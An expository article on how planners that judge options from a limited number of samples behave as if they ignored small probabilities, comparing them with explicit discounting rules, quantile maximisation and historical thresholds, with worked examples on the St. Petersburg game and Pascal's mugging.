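# Which decision rule a planner follows when it judges options from a limited number of samples

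## Deciding from samples, and why rare outcomes are the hard case

A finite-sample planner is an agent that judges its options by simulating them. It draws a limited number of possible outcomes for each option, averages how good they are, and picks the option with the highest average. Many programs that play games or plan under uncertainty work roughly this way, and some psychologists think that people do too. If an outcome's probability is much smaller than one divided by the number of draws, the outcome will usually not appear in the sample. The planner then chooses as though that outcome could not happen, although nobody instructed it to ignore small probabilities. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the early eighteenth century about whether a sensible agent should ignore them and, if so, by what rule.

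### Lotteries and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an uncertain option as a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses holidays to show how one could arrive at such numbers. Suppose an agent likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find Bangkok's utility, one varies the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

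The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = Σ p(o) × u(o)

For the holiday lottery this gives 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility already accounts for the fact that a second million dollars may be worth less to someone than the first, so a second million units of utility is worth exactly as much as the first million. An agent therefore can't justify turning down a lottery over 10,000 units by saying that the prize is worth less than it sounds.

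One argument for expected utility theory appeals to the long run. If an agent faces the same gamble many times, its average gain per trial will very probably be close to the gamble's expected utility (Kosonen, 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). This follows from the law of large numbers, which is also why sampling works. The average of enough simulated outcomes will very probably be close to the expected utility too.

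### Sampling instead of summing

An exact calculation needs the full list of outcomes, and for most real problems that list is far too long. In *One and Done*, a paper on human judgement, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out that only six variables can form more than 3 million different causal structures, and that there are over 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. *DESPOT* (2016) presents an algorithm that uses a set of sampled scenarios to plan in problems with up to 10^56 states.

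In games, depth makes full search difficult. If there are B continuations at each step and the game lasts D steps, a full search takes time proportional to B^D. Simulating N games for each candidate move takes time proportional to N × B × D, according to Tesauro and Galperin (2025) in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1990s paper that went online much later. With B = 20, D = 25 and N = 10,000, the full search needs about 3 × 10^32 steps and the simulation needs 5 million. For each legal move, their backgammon program played the game to its end many times with random dice and averaged the points won or lost. It then made the move with the best average.

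Reduced to its essentials, the procedure has three steps.

1. For each option, draw n outcomes at random, each outcome coming up with its true probability.
2. Average the utilities of those n outcomes.
3. Pick the option with the highest average.

The number n is the sample budget. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) describes Sparse Sampling, a well-known algorithm that carries out these steps at every level of a tree of future decisions. Monte Carlo tree search, a related and more widely used method, follows the steps less closely. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it runs a number of simulations and returns the action with the best estimate, but it chooses which action to try next partly by how well each has done so far, so the options do not all get the same n.

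In backgammon, missing a rare outcome does little harm. A game ends with a win or loss of one, two or three points, so the largest swing is six points. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can change the value of a move by at most 6 × 0.0001 = 0.0006 points, while Tesauro and Galperin put the typical difference between candidate moves at around 0.01. Shazman and colleagues also assume bounded rewards, between 0 and 1 at each step. Without such limits, missing a rare outcome can matter much more. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million units adds 100 units to an option's expected utility, but a planner that draws a few hundred samples will probably never encounter that outcome.

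Vul and colleagues cite a statistics textbook by Gelman and others for the point that 100 samples are often enough for reasonable inference, but it may take 2,500 or more to avoid discounting rare events. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes plain Monte Carlo sampling as inefficient for estimating how often autonomous systems will fail in safety-critical settings, where failures are extremely improbable.

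### The standard example

Suppose an agent can choose either 1 unit of utility for certain or a lottery with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 units and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected utility is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the lottery.

A finite-sample planner with n = 100 faces the same choice. Every draw from the certain option is 1, so its average is 1. If none of the 100 draws from the lottery is the prize, the lottery's average is 0 / 100 = 0, and the planner takes the certain unit. If the prize comes up once, the lottery's average is (1 × 10,000 + 99 × 0) / 100 = 100, ten times its true value of 10, and the planner takes the lottery.

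With 100 draws, the average can only be 0, 100, 200 and so on, so no single run can produce the correct value of 10. The method is still unbiased in the statistical sense, because the estimates would average 10 over many runs. But the planner decides from a single run, and the chance that all 100 draws miss the prize is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. So about nine times in ten, it underestimates the lottery and takes the certain unit. The rest of the time, it greatly overestimates the lottery and chooses it.

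If the prize does not appear in the samples, its size has no effect on the average, which would still be 0 if the prize were 10 million units instead of 10,000. This makes the planner look like an agent with a rule about small probabilities.

The planner can accept an option with a rare but very large loss, so its behaviour should not be read as caution. Suppose an option gives 2 units with probability 0.999 and loses 10,000 units with probability 0.001. Its expected utility is 1.998 − 10 = −8.002. If the planner draws 100 samples, the loss does not appear in about nine runs out of ten. The sample average in those runs is 2, so the planner prefers this option to a certain 1.

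### Two problems with rare, huge payoffs

The St. Petersburg game is the older of the two classic puzzles about such gambles. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2^k units of utility if the first heads comes on toss k. This has probability 2^−k, so each possible value of k adds 2^−k × 2^k = 1 unit to the expected utility. Since k has no upper limit, the expected utility is infinite, and an agent that maximises it should give up any finite amount to play. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, the player has a 3/4 probability of winning no more than 4 units.

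The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version, with a die in place of the coin, in a 1713 letter to his colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In February 1714 he wrote again with an explanation. He argued that the fair value of a gamble is not always its average, because "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected and counted for nulls" (translated by Richard Pulskamp in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013). This was the first explicit rule for neglecting improbable outcomes, though Bernoulli did not specify how small the probability had to be.

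Bernoulli tried to set a threshold for ignoring small probabilities in a 1728 letter to Gabriel Cramer, who had proposed a coin version of the game with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. He argued that no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play, so such a person must regard winning 32 coins or more as impossible. The probability of winning that much is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. If every probability up to 1/32 counts as zero, the game is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 8 = 2 coins. Bernoulli was dissatisfied with this result because he could see no way to fix the exact threshold, and no reason to ignore a chance of 1/100 but not one of 1/99. When he repeated the calculation in 1732, he included the 16-coin prize, whose probability is exactly 1/32, and got a value of 2½ coins. The experiment in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), which offered people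 St. Petersburg gambles of varying length, gives some support to his idea as a description of how people behave.

The second puzzle, Pascal's mugging, is much younger. It is an offer with a promised payoff so large that expected utility favours accepting it at almost any probability that it is true. The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for an operation that grows extremely fast. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. The expression is so short that a reasoner that assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses with longer descriptions will not lower this one nearly enough to offset the stakes. Yudkowsky was worried about an artificial intelligence that followed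 the calculation faithfully, and wondered what protects human beings: "Do I drop sufficiently small probabilities from consideration entirely?"

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, restated the problem as a dialogue with more manageable figures. A mugger who forgot to bring a gun has to bargain for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in exchange. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The expected gain is 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days against a loss of 1, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

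Any rule about small probabilities has to do more in the St. Petersburg game than in the mugging. The mugging depends on one outcome, so an agent that ignores that outcome has no further reason to pay. In the St. Petersburg game, no single prize adds more than 1 unit to the expected value, so ignoring one prize, or even a thousand, doesn't help, and the agent has to deal with the whole tail.

### Choosing as if by a rule

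A planner that draws a million samples has a chance of about 10^6 × 10^−16 = 10^−10 of ever drawing the reward promised by Bostrom's mugger, so it will almost certainly keep the wallet. A mugger who knows how the planner works is a harder test. The planner's refusal raises the questions of which explicit rule it resembles, such as Bernoulli's neglect of improbable cases or a rule that trims the extremes of the whole distribution, and whether the resemblance is a protection or a defect.

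Whether the long-run argument supports accepting a gamble depends on the gamble. Suppose an agent faces the standard example 10,000 times. Taking the certain unit each time yields 10,000 units, while the lottery yields ten prizes on average, or 100,000 units. The lottery does better unless it pays out at most once, which has probability 0.999^10,000 + 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^9,999, or about 0.0005. Refusing the lottery is plainly a mistake here. If the agent instead pays Bostrom's mugger 10,000 times, it loses 10,000 units, and the chance that even one promise comes true is about 10^−12. Kosonen notes more generally that the long-run argument works only under assumptions about which gambles will come up. A planner with n = 100 will usually refuse both offers because its samples will usually include neither payoff. With n = 100,000 it would almost always accept the lottery and still refuse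 the mugger, so what it neglects depends on how much computing it can do.

Here, a planner "follows" a rule if it chooses as if it did. Decision theorists often speak this way. An agent whose preferences meet certain conditions "can be represented as maximising expected utility", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if it never multiplies a utility by a probability. A planner can likewise match a de minimis rule, which is any rule that lets an agent ignore chances below a fixed threshold t, even though none of the planner's three steps compares a probability with a threshold or anything else. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. By that standard, a planner that happened to draw no prizes has not judged a 1 in 1,000 chance to be negligible, but comparing it with explicit rules requires only its choices.

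Those choices vary from run to run, whereas an agent with a threshold of 1 in 500 takes the certain unit in the standard example every time. A natural comparison therefore uses the planner's majority choice, the option it picks in more than half of repeated runs of the same decision. Even the majority choice in a single decision is weak evidence of which rule the planner follows, because very different agents can choose the same option. An agent that ignores no probability, but for which no prize can be worth more than 500 units, also turns down the lottery, since it values the lottery at 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, which is less than 1. If the certain payment is lowered to 0.1, the agent with the ceiling takes the lottery, because 0.5 exceeds 0.1, while the agent with the threshold still refuses it. The majority choice of the planner with n = 100 matches the threshold agent's, because in nine runs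 out of ten the planner's average for the lottery is 0 and it takes the 0.1.

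## The explicit rules to compare the planner with

In the standard example, the agent with a threshold, an agent that cares only about the median outcome, and an agent that picks whichever option is more likely to turn out better all take the certain unit. Finding out which of them a finite-sample planner resembles requires definitions exact enough to compute with and decisions on which the rules disagree. Chapter 4 of Kosonen's thesis provides both for the rules that discount small probabilities.

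Most of these rules can be tried out on a single choice between two lotteries:

- A pays $10 with probability 0.5, $100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $10 with probability 0.49, $100 with probability 0.02, and otherwise nothing.

Each dollar counts as one unit of utility. The threshold t is 0.03, which is implausibly high but keeps the arithmetic simple. The expected utility of A is 0.5 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 6, and that of B is 0.49 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 6.9.

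One reason to choose B doesn't depend on expected utility. Suppose one random number between 1 and 100 settles both lotteries. On 1 to 49 both pay $10, on 51 both pay $100, and on 52 to 100 neither pays anything. On 50, A pays $10 and B pays $100. B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more, so in decision theory B is said to dominate A. A rule that leads an agent to choose A is therefore flawed.

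### Ignoring single outcomes

Under Naive Discounting, the agent deletes every outcome whose own probability is below t. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so they add up to 1 again, and then maximises expected utility. Kosonen treats outcomes with equal utility as one outcome, since the result would otherwise depend on how finely one describes them.

At t = 0.03 both lotteries lose their $100 prize:

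A: 0.5 / 0.99 × 10 ≈ 5.05

B: 0.49 / 0.98 × 10 = 5

The agent therefore picks A by mistake, even though B differs only in paying $100 instead of $10 on the number 50. The agent counts the $10 because it is a common outcome in A, but ignores the $100 because it is a rare outcome in B, so the higher payment makes B look worse.

Naive Discounting also makes an agent indifferent between nothing and a free chance, below t, of winning $1,000,000. Lexical Discounting fixes this with a tie-break. The agent compares the discounted expected utilities first and, if they are equal, compares the ordinary expected utilities. It now accepts the free chance of a million. But the discounted expected utilities of A and B are 5.05 and 5, so the tie-break does not apply and the agent still picks A.

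### Ignoring states of the world

State Discounting applies the threshold to states of the world, such as "the number is 50", instead of outcomes. The agent deletes every state with a probability below t, rescales the rest, and uses the same tie-break as before. A state could be as narrow as one likes, so Kosonen groups together all the numbers on which the payoffs are the same. Which payoffs have to match depends on the version of the rule:

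- In pairwise State Discounting, the agent compares two options at a time and forms the states anew for each pair.
- In set-dependent State Discounting, it forms the states once, from the payoffs of all available options together.
- In baseline State Discounting, it forms the states for each option separately, by comparing that option with the status quo.

With only two options, the pairwise and set-dependent versions are the same. The states for A and B are 1–49, 50, 51 and 52–100, with probabilities 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49. If the agent ignores the two rare states, each lottery is worth 0.49 / 0.98 × 10 = 5. The agent breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility and correctly picks B.

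This success depends on both lotteries using the same random number. Suppose instead that each lottery has its own coin, which pays $10 on heads, nothing on tails and $100 if it lands on its edge. The probabilities of the payoffs are the same as before, but there are now nine states, one for each combination of the two coins. The agent ignores every state in which a coin lands on its edge, because each has a probability below 0.03. The four remaining states have a total probability of 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. In these states, A pays $10 with probability 0.5 × 0.98 / 0.9702 ≈ 0.505, and B pays $10 with probability 0.49 × 0.99 / 0.9702 = 0.5. The agent values A at 5.05 and B at 5, so it switches to A. A planner can also test its options on the same simulated states or on separate ones, so it is worth checking whether its choices depend on this too.

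The baseline version favours A even with a single random number. Compared with receiving nothing, A has a rare state with probability 0.01 (the number 51), and B has one with probability 0.02 (the numbers 50 and 51). Deleting these states gives values of 5.05 for A and 5 for B, the same as under Naive Discounting.

Pairwise State Discounting has a further problem, which appears with three options. Kosonen's example again uses a random number from 1 to 100, this time with t = 0.02:

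| Number | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3–100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

Between X and Y, the numbers 1 and 2 form one state, because X pays $1,000 on both and Y pays $10 on both. That state has probability 0.02, which is not below the threshold, so the agent counts it. X is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 and Y is worth 10, so the agent prefers X. Between Y and Z, the number 1 is a state of its own with probability 0.01. The agent ignores it and prefers Y, which pays $10 on every other number while Z pays $1. Between Z and X, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, because Z pays different amounts on them. The agent ignores both and prefers Z, which pays $1 on the other 98 numbers while X pays nothing. The agent therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and has no best option when all three are available.

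A set-dependent agent choosing from all three options ignores the numbers 1 and 2 throughout. It ranks Y first, Z second and X last, without a cycle. But if Z becomes unavailable, the numbers 1 and 2 merge into one state again and the agent switches from Y to X, although neither option has changed. The baseline version values the options at 20, 10 and 1 whatever else is available, so it produces neither the cycle nor the switch.

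### Ignoring the extremes of the distribution

Stochastic Discounting applies the threshold to the probability of doing at least this well. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the possible gains in increasing order, and let P(≥x) be the probability of gaining x or more. The value of the gains is

P(≥x₁) × u(x₁) + P(≥x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + P(≥xₘ) × [u(xₘ) − u(xₘ₋₁)]

where xₘ is the largest gain for which P(≥xₘ) is still at least t. If the sum continued to the largest gain of all, it would equal the ordinary expected utility. Stopping at xₘ amounts to treating every larger gain as though it were only xₘ. The agent calculates the value of losses in the same way, starting with the smallest loss, and adds it to the value of the gains.

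For both A and B, the probability of gaining at least $10 is 0.51. The probability of gaining at least $100 is 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B. Both are below 0.03, so the sum stops after its first term. Each lottery is worth 0.51 × 10 = 5.1, and the tie-break selects B. This rule avoids the mistake of Naive Discounting because paying $100 instead of $10 on the number 50 leaves the probability of gaining at least $10 unchanged.

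This rule has two versions, one for changes from a baseline and one for final totals. Kosonen illustrates the difference with a choice, at t = 0.02, between a certain $1 and a gamble that loses $1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise wins $10. An agent that looks at changes ignores the loss and values the gamble at 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so it accepts. An agent that already owns $2,000 and looks at final totals is certain to end up with at least $1,000, even if it loses the gamble. It values the gamble at 1,000 + 0.99 × 1,010 = 1,999.9 and the certain $1 at 2,001, so it refuses. A finite-sample planner is like the first agent in that its existing wealth doesn't affect its choice, because adding $2,000 to every outcome adds $2,000 to every average.

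In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) propose Tail Discounting as a more defensible alternative to ignoring individual outcomes. An outcome is "normal" if the probability of doing at least as well and the probability of doing at least as badly are both at least t. The agent maximises expected utility supposing that a normal outcome occurs. In effect, it orders the outcomes from worst to best and removes probability t from each end. If an outcome straddles a cutoff, the agent removes only the part of its probability that lies beyond the cutoff.

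For A, the upper slice of 0.03 consists of the $100 prize (0.01) and part of the $10 outcome (0.02). For B, it consists of the $100 prize (0.02) and part of the $10 outcome (0.01). The lower slice is part of the zero outcome for both. Removing the two slices leaves each lottery with a 0.48 chance of $10 in a middle section of 0.94, which is worth 0.48 / 0.94 × 10 ≈ 5.11. The lotteries therefore tie, and the tie-break selects B.

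Beckstead and Thomas break ties by the expected value of the extreme outcomes, while Kosonen uses the full expected utility. The two methods always agree because the full expected utility is (1 − 2t) times the average of the middle plus 2t times the average of the extremes. If the middles are equal, only the extremes can make a difference.

Tail Discounting is also close to risk-weighted expected utility, a well-known theory of risk aversion in which a function r transforms the probabilities before the value is calculated. Leaving tie-breaks aside, r(p) is 0 up to t, 1 from 1 − t upwards, and (p − t) / (1 − 2t) in between. Substituting these values for the cumulative probabilities in the sum for Stochastic Discounting, and continuing the sum to the last term, gives the tail-discounted value of any lottery over gains. At t = 0.03, a 0.9 chance of a prize keeps its weight of 0.9 under Stochastic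 Discounting but gets 0.87 / 0.94 ≈ 0.926 under Tail Discounting, so Tail Discounting can change the value of a lottery that contains no rare outcome.

Stochastic and Tail Discounting avoid the dominated choice and the cycle, though both violate another standard axiom, Independence.

### Rules that do not discount

A planner might also resemble an agent that maximises a quantile of the utility distribution instead of its mean. Such an agent never has to decide which probabilities are too small to count. Manski (1986) studied these agents in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, and Rostek (2010) later gave the rule an axiomatic foundation in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*. The τ-quantile of a lottery is the smallest utility z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least τ. With τ = 0.5 the agent maximises the median. With τ = 0 it considers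 only the worst possible outcome, and with τ = 1 only the best.

The median of both A and B is $10, so a median maximiser is indifferent between them even though B dominates A. A quantile maximiser never strictly prefers a dominated option, but it is sometimes indifferent between that option and one that dominates it. Manski noticed this weakness and proposed using further criteria to break ties. The 0.985 quantile would break the tie here, since it is $10 for A and $100 for B.

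Quantile maximisers respond only to the ranking of outcomes. In the standard example, the prize affects the choice only if τ is above 0.999, and its size doesn't matter as long as it exceeds 1 unit. The same is true of Manski's second model, in which the agent maximises the probability of getting more than some fixed level of utility.

*Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) considers an agent that chooses whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better outcome. In the standard example, the certain unit wins with probability 0.999. If one random number determines the outcomes of both A and B, B does better with probability 0.01 and A never does, so the agent picks B. If each has its own random number, A wins with probability 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.2548 and B wins with probability 0.49 × 0.49 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.2599. The agent still picks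 B, but by a much smaller margin relative to the probabilities involved.

A planner with n = 1 draws one outcome from each option and picks the option with the higher outcome. If it settles ties with a fair coin, it picks the first option in more than half of its runs exactly when that option is more likely than the other to give the higher outcome, so its majority choice follows this rule. For larger n, the same holds for averages of n draws. If one option is a lottery and the other is a certain payment, the planner picks the lottery in most runs whenever the median of the lottery's n-draw average exceeds the payment. At n = 1, this is median maximisation.

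### The thresholds people have proposed

A discounting rule makes no predictions until t has a value. The French naturalist Buffon proposed one in a 1777 essay, translated into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010). He wanted a risk that reasonable people disregard even though the stakes are as high as possible. According to his mortality tables, the odds were 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day, and a healthy man of that age does not worry about dying before tomorrow. Buffon concluded that any probability of 1/10,000 or less should count as zero, for hopes as well as for fears. He thought one could bet at even odds that a man who bought a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks would die before he won.

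Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, approved of the method but thought the number too high. In a letter of 1762, he objected that the tables include people who are already ill and who are certainly not free of fear, and he suggested 1 in 100,000 instead. Buffon conceded that the risk for a healthy man might be somewhat below 1 in 10,000, but saw little need to lower the number that much.

The mathematician Condorcet also used mortality figures. According to Kosonen, Condorcet's threshold of 1/144,768 was the difference between the risks of dying within a day at 47 and at 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a recent defender of discounting, treats the chance of 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as negligible, which puts his threshold at about 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in a quadrillion. Monton thinks the threshold is up to each individual. Kosonen finds this reasonable for personal preferences but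 less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects really are better. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* also lists arbitrariness among the main objections.

Monton's threshold is smaller than Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1/32 by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Agents with Buffon's, Condorcet's or Monton's threshold would all accept the lottery in the standard example, because 1 in 1,000 is well above each threshold. They would all ignore Bostrom's mugger, whose promise has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. But Monton's threshold is only about nine times higher than that probability, so an agent using it would not ignore a mugger who seemed ten times as credible.

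The cutoff can differ between decisions. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops a theory based on stochastic dominance, in which an agent may sometimes ignore a set of outcomes if it is improbable enough. How improbable it must be depends on the more likely payoffs at stake and on how uncertain the agent's situation already is.

### Telling the rules apart

*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) compares data on risky choice with a library of eight decision rules. Its results depend on which rules the library includes, and do not identify the psychological mechanism. A planner's mechanism is already known, so we only need to find the rule that best predicts its choices. A few well-chosen decisions eliminate most of the candidate rules.

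The table gives the choices for t = 0.03, calculated from the definitions above. In the "four prizes" decision, the agent chooses between a certain $1 and a lottery that pays $100, $101, $102 or $103, each with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing. In the "likely prize" decision, it chooses between a 0.9 chance of $10 and a certain $9.10. In the "large prize" decision, it chooses between a 0.4 chance of $10,000 and a certain $1.

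| Rule | Standard example | Four prizes | Likely prize | Large prize | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | lottery | lottery | certain | lottery | B |
| Naive, Lexical, baseline State Discounting | certain | certain | certain | lottery | A |
| Pairwise, set-dependent State Discounting | certain | certain | certain | lottery | B with one number, A with two coins |
| Stochastic Discounting | certain | lottery | certain | lottery | B |
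| Tail Discounting | certain | lottery | lottery | lottery | B |
| Median | certain | certain | lottery | certain | indifferent |
| Most probable winner | certain | certain | lottery | certain | B |

The signs to look for in a planner's choices are these:

- **Is the choice deterministic?** An agent with an explicit rule can vary its choice only when it is indifferent. For the planner, one has to record how often it picks each option as well as its majority choice.
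- **Is the threshold fixed?** One can lower the probability of a prize while raising its size to compensate, and note where the agent stops accepting. With a fixed threshold, that point stays the same whatever the other payoffs are and however much computing the agent can do.
- **Does the threshold apply to single outcomes or to cumulative probability?** In the four-prizes decision, each prize is below the threshold but their total probability of 0.04 is above it. Naive Discounting values the lottery at 0, Stochastic Discounting at 0.04 × 100 + 0.03 × 1 = 4.03, and Tail Discounting at 0.01 × 100 / 0.94 ≈ 1.06.
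- **Does the agent depart from expected utility when nothing is rare?** The 0.9 chance of $10 is worth 9 under most of the discounting rules and about 9.26 under Tail Discounting, which is enough to beat $9.10.
- **Does the size of a fairly likely prize matter?** A median maximiser turns down a 0.4 chance of any prize, however large, in favour of a certain $1. None of the discounting rules in the table leads to this choice once the prize is large enough.
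- **Does the choice depend on anything besides the two lotteries' own probabilities?** A switch when the lotteries stop sharing a random number, or when a third option disappears, points to State Discounting. A switch when every payoff rises by the same amount points to the version of Stochastic Discounting that looks at final totals.

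## Calculating what a given number of samples will miss

You can check a finite-sample planner for most of these signs by hand, because its three steps determine the probability of each choice. The calculation starts with the probability that an outcome never appears in the samples.

### The chance of a miss

A single draw misses an outcome of probability p with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability

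(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation works for small p because ln(1 − p) is then almost exactly −p. In the standard example with n = 100, the exact value is 0.90479 and the approximate value is 0.90484. The chance of a miss therefore depends on the product np, the average number of times the outcome comes up in n samples.

| Probability of the outcome | Runs that miss it |
|---|---|
| 0.1/n | 90% |
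| 0.69/n | 50% |
| 1/n | 37% |
| 2/n | 14% |
| 3/n | 5% |

The share of runs that miss an outcome falls gradually as the outcome's probability p rises. There is no sharp cutoff at p = 1/n, where the outcome still appears in 63% of runs. For the share that miss it to fall from 95% to 5%, p has to rise by a factor of 58. People also miss rare outcomes when they sample. Participants in *Adolescents display distinctive tolerance to ambiguity and to uncertainty* drew about 11 samples before choosing and saw the rare event in only 38% of cases.

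Engineers who simulate catastrophes have the same difficulty. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, point out that estimating a tiny probability by counting hits will more likely than not give zero. They calculate that (1 − p) / (p × ε² × α) samples are enough to estimate a probability p to within a fraction ε of its true value, with confidence 1 − α. For the prize in the standard example, an estimate within 50% of the truth at 95% confidence would take 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.25 × 0.05), or about 80,000 samples. This figure is conservative, but choosing correctly does take far fewer samples than estimating accurately. With 3,000 samples, the planner misses the prize in only 5% of runs and correctly takes the lottery in the rest.

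### The average estimate and the typical run

If the prize in the standard example falls from 10,000 units to 500, the lottery is worth 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the certain unit instead. The table gives the share of runs in which the planner takes each lottery, assuming it keeps the certain unit in a tie.

| Sample budget n | Prize of 10,000 (worth 10) | Prize of 500 (worth 0.5) |
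|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 499 | 39% | 39% |
| 693 | 50% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 0.2% |

Up to 499 samples, the planner treats the good lottery and the bad one exactly alike, because a single prize puts either lottery's average above 1 and no prize leaves it at 0. Within that range, more samples make the planner more likely to take the bad lottery. From 500 samples on, one prize of 500 no longer beats the certain unit, and the planner begins to tell the two lotteries apart. At 10,000 samples, a single prize of 10,000 only ties with the certain unit, so the planner needs two prizes to choose the good lottery, and it almost always gets them.

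The planner's estimates are unbiased, so on average it doesn't discount anything. The prize comes up np times in n draws on average, so the average estimate is np × 10,000 / n = 10,000p = 10 for any n. With n = 100, the estimate is 0 in 90.5% of runs and averages about 105 in the other 9.5%, which gives an overall average of 10.

A run with an estimate of 100 can't make up for nine runs with an estimate of 0, because each run ends in a choice that depends only on which average was higher. If the planner pooled the estimates from 1,000 runs of 100 samples each before choosing, it would be a planner with 100,000 samples. So the planner ignores the prize in a typical run and gives it far too much weight in the occasional run that draws it. Among n samples, the share that are prizes is either 0 or at least 1/n. With 100 samples, a planner that draws a prize whose true probability is 0.1% therefore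 treats that probability as at least 1%.

The two kinds of error reduce expected utility by different amounts here. With n = 100, a planner that faces the good lottery gets an expected utility of 0.095 × 10 + 0.905 × 1 ≈ 1.86, when it could have had 10. If it faces the bad lottery, it gets 0.095 × 0.5 + 0.905 × 1 ≈ 0.95, when it could have had 1.

### Where the threshold lies

The planner's majority choice changes where half of all runs miss the prize. Setting (1 − p)^n = 1/2 gives

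p = 1 − 2^(−1/n) ≈ 0.69/n

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With 100 samples, the planner's majority choice is that of an agent that ignores probabilities below about 0.69%, provided that one appearance of the prize is enough to settle the matter. This is so whenever the prize is more than n times the certain payment.

For smaller prizes the threshold is higher. Suppose the planner with 100 samples chooses between a certain unit and a lottery with a prize of 80. Drawing the prize once gives an average of only 0.8, so the planner chooses the lottery only if it draws the prize at least twice. This happens in most runs only if the prize's probability is above about 1.67%, whereas expected utility favours the lottery from 1/80 = 1.25%. Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that agents ignore very small probabilities regardless of the utilities involved. The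 planner does this in most runs when the prize is very large, but for modest prizes the probability below which it usually rejects the lottery depends on the size of the prize.

### The match with Tail Discounting

Let F(x) be the probability that one draw is no better than x. The best of n independent draws is no better than x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)^n (Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). This equals 1/2 when the chance that one draw is better than x is 1 − 2^(−1/n), or about 0.69/n. The best draw therefore typically lies near the point where an agent using Tail Discounting with t = 0.69/n cuts off the upper tail. By the same argument, the worst draw typically lies near the lower cut.

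The threshold of 0.03 used in the earlier comparison of rules corresponds to 23 samples. The planner made the following choices in four of those decisions.

| Decision | Tail Discounting, t = 0.03 | Runs in which the planner with n = 23 takes the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Standard example | certain | 2% |
| Four prizes | lottery | 61% |
| Likely prize | lottery | 59% |
| Large prize | lottery | over 99.9% |

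The majority choice agrees with Tail Discounting in all four decisions, and no other rule in the earlier table makes all four choices. The four-prizes decision rules out Naive Discounting. Each prize has a probability of only 0.01, but the planner draws at least one of the four with probability 1 − 0.96^23 ≈ 0.61.

The agreement on the likely prize depends on the exact number of samples. With 23 samples, the planner chooses the likely prize over a certain $9.10 only if it draws the $10 at least 21 times, which happens in 59% of runs. With 22 samples it still needs 21, which happens in only 34% of runs, so its majority choice switches to the certain payment.

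Tail Discounting predicts well where the planner's cut lies, but poorly how much weight the planner gives to outcomes just inside the cut. If the certain payment in the four-prizes decision rises from $1 to $3, an agent using Tail Discounting refuses the lottery, because it values the lottery at only $1.06. The planner still takes the lottery in 61% of runs, since a single prize in 23 draws brings the average to at least 100/23 ≈ 4.35. This majority choice matches that of expected utility and Stochastic Discounting, which value the lottery at $4.06 and $4.03.

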